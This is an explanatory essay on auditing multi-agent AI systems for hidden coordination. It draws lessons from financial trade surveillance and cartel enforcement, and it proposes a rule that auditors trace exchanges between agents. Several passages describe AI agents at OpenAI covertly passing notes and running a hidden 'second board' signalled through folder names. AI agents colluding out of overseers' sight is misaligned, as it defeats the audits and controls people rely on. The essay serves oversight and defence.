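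Financial regulators have worked on connecting records. After US share prices briefly collapsed on 6 May 2010, regulators took almost five months to publish a full account, partly because different exchanges and brokers held the data. The United States has since built the Consolidated Audit Trail, which follows an order from the broker through every exchange that handles it. Firms have to synchronise their clocks and report in a common format. Organisations whose agents work together need the same tracing, synchronised clocks and common format on a smaller scale.

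The system costs roughly 200 million dollars a year, and good data hasn't always led to quick action. US prosecutors didn't charge a trader in London with contributing to the 2010 crash until 2015, although his orders had gone through a regulated exchange that had already questioned him about his trading. That case concerned manipulation by one person, but as at OpenAI, people had noticed something odd long before anyone drew the right conclusion. Brokers in many countries must now report suspicious orders to a regulator even if they can't prove abuse. Employees who see agents passing notes should similarly have to report it to a team outside the project.

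Some of the practice in cartel enforcement and trading surveillance does not carry over to AI agents. Cartel law deals with agreements between separate companies, so two agents inside one company generally fall outside it, and only the company's own managers can act. Traders and companies keep their identities for years, whereas an agent may exist for an hour. Trading orders also have fixed fields, while agents can hide a signal in almost anything. Companies do have one advantage over cartel authorities, because they can rerun their agents without the suspected channel and see what changes.

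AI developers are also starting to face public bodies with similar powers. The US Federal Trade Commission, a competition authority, has opened an industry-wide investigation of AI labs. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. A court can order OpenAI to produce records that Transluce can only request. However, both proceedings concern past events, and neither replaces regular checks.

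### Whether existing standards are flexible enough

Auditors can make a good case that they don't need new standards. Existing standards already require them to find the largest risks and gather enough evidence about them, and hidden coordination is another risk. Auditors have also long separated the person who submits a payment from the person who approves it, and their training warns them that the two can collude to defeat this control. An auditor who applies the same thinking to agents will ask whether the submitting and approving agents can communicate.

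A detailed rule could also become outdated quickly. Auditors following a rule to search the contents of shared files would have missed OpenAI's second board, which used folder names.

The texts support the auditors on one point, since none of them prevents an auditor from examining coordination. But if auditors had visited OpenAI in early June 2026, when the board was about three weeks old, they could have missed it and still complied with all of these rules. An internal auditor would have looked at the package server only if it was in that year's plan. A certification auditor could have confirmed that event logs existed. Under the EU code, the company should have considered collusion in its risk assessment, but a laboratory test might have been enough. An Illinois-style audit would have depended on what OpenAI had promised. A curious auditor could have found the board under any of these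 rules.

The flexibility argument also depends on auditors having methods to choose from. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* lists multi-agent evaluation among the gaps that researchers and standards bodies still have to fill. A principle requiring auditors to gather sufficient evidence is of little help if nobody has established what counts as sufficient evidence of coordination.

Most of these problems would be avoided if auditors of agents that share a system had to trace a sample of exchanges from the agent that wrote each message to the agent that read it, and report how many they could not trace. This rule would apply to files, folder names and any other channel agents use in future. The Institute of Internal Auditors could introduce it through its Topical Requirements, which set minimum expectations for audits of particular subjects, such as cybersecurity. A Topical Requirement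 for systems of AI agents would make this tracing mandatory rather than optional, without prescribing a detector.

| | What organisations need | Present practice | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records | Who wrote and read what in every shared place | Event logs under ISO/IEC 42001 | Logs can pass without reads or a separate identity for each run |
| Records | Linked records when several organisations' agents take part | Financial markets have them; agent marketplaces depend on contracts | No common duty to keep or share them |
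| Methods | Samples that contain whole exchanges | Auditors draw separate items | A random 5% of transcripts has both sides of 0.25% of two-agent exchanges |
| Methods | Tests for coordination with known error rates | The EU code names collusion; developers choose the tests | No agreed test or pass mark |
| People | Investigators who combine technical and business knowledge | Competition authorities have such teams; most auditors lack the skills | No qualification shows that someone can do this work |
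| People | Evaluators who don't depend on the developer | Developers choose them and often pay them | No settled funding or common rules on conflicts of interest |
| Authority | Someone who can pause agents on suspicion | Each company decides who that is | Audits needn't test whether a pause works |
| Authority | Outsiders who can demand records and publish findings | METR has broad access at Anthropic; OpenAI's pilots allow less | Access rests mostly on agreements with the developer |
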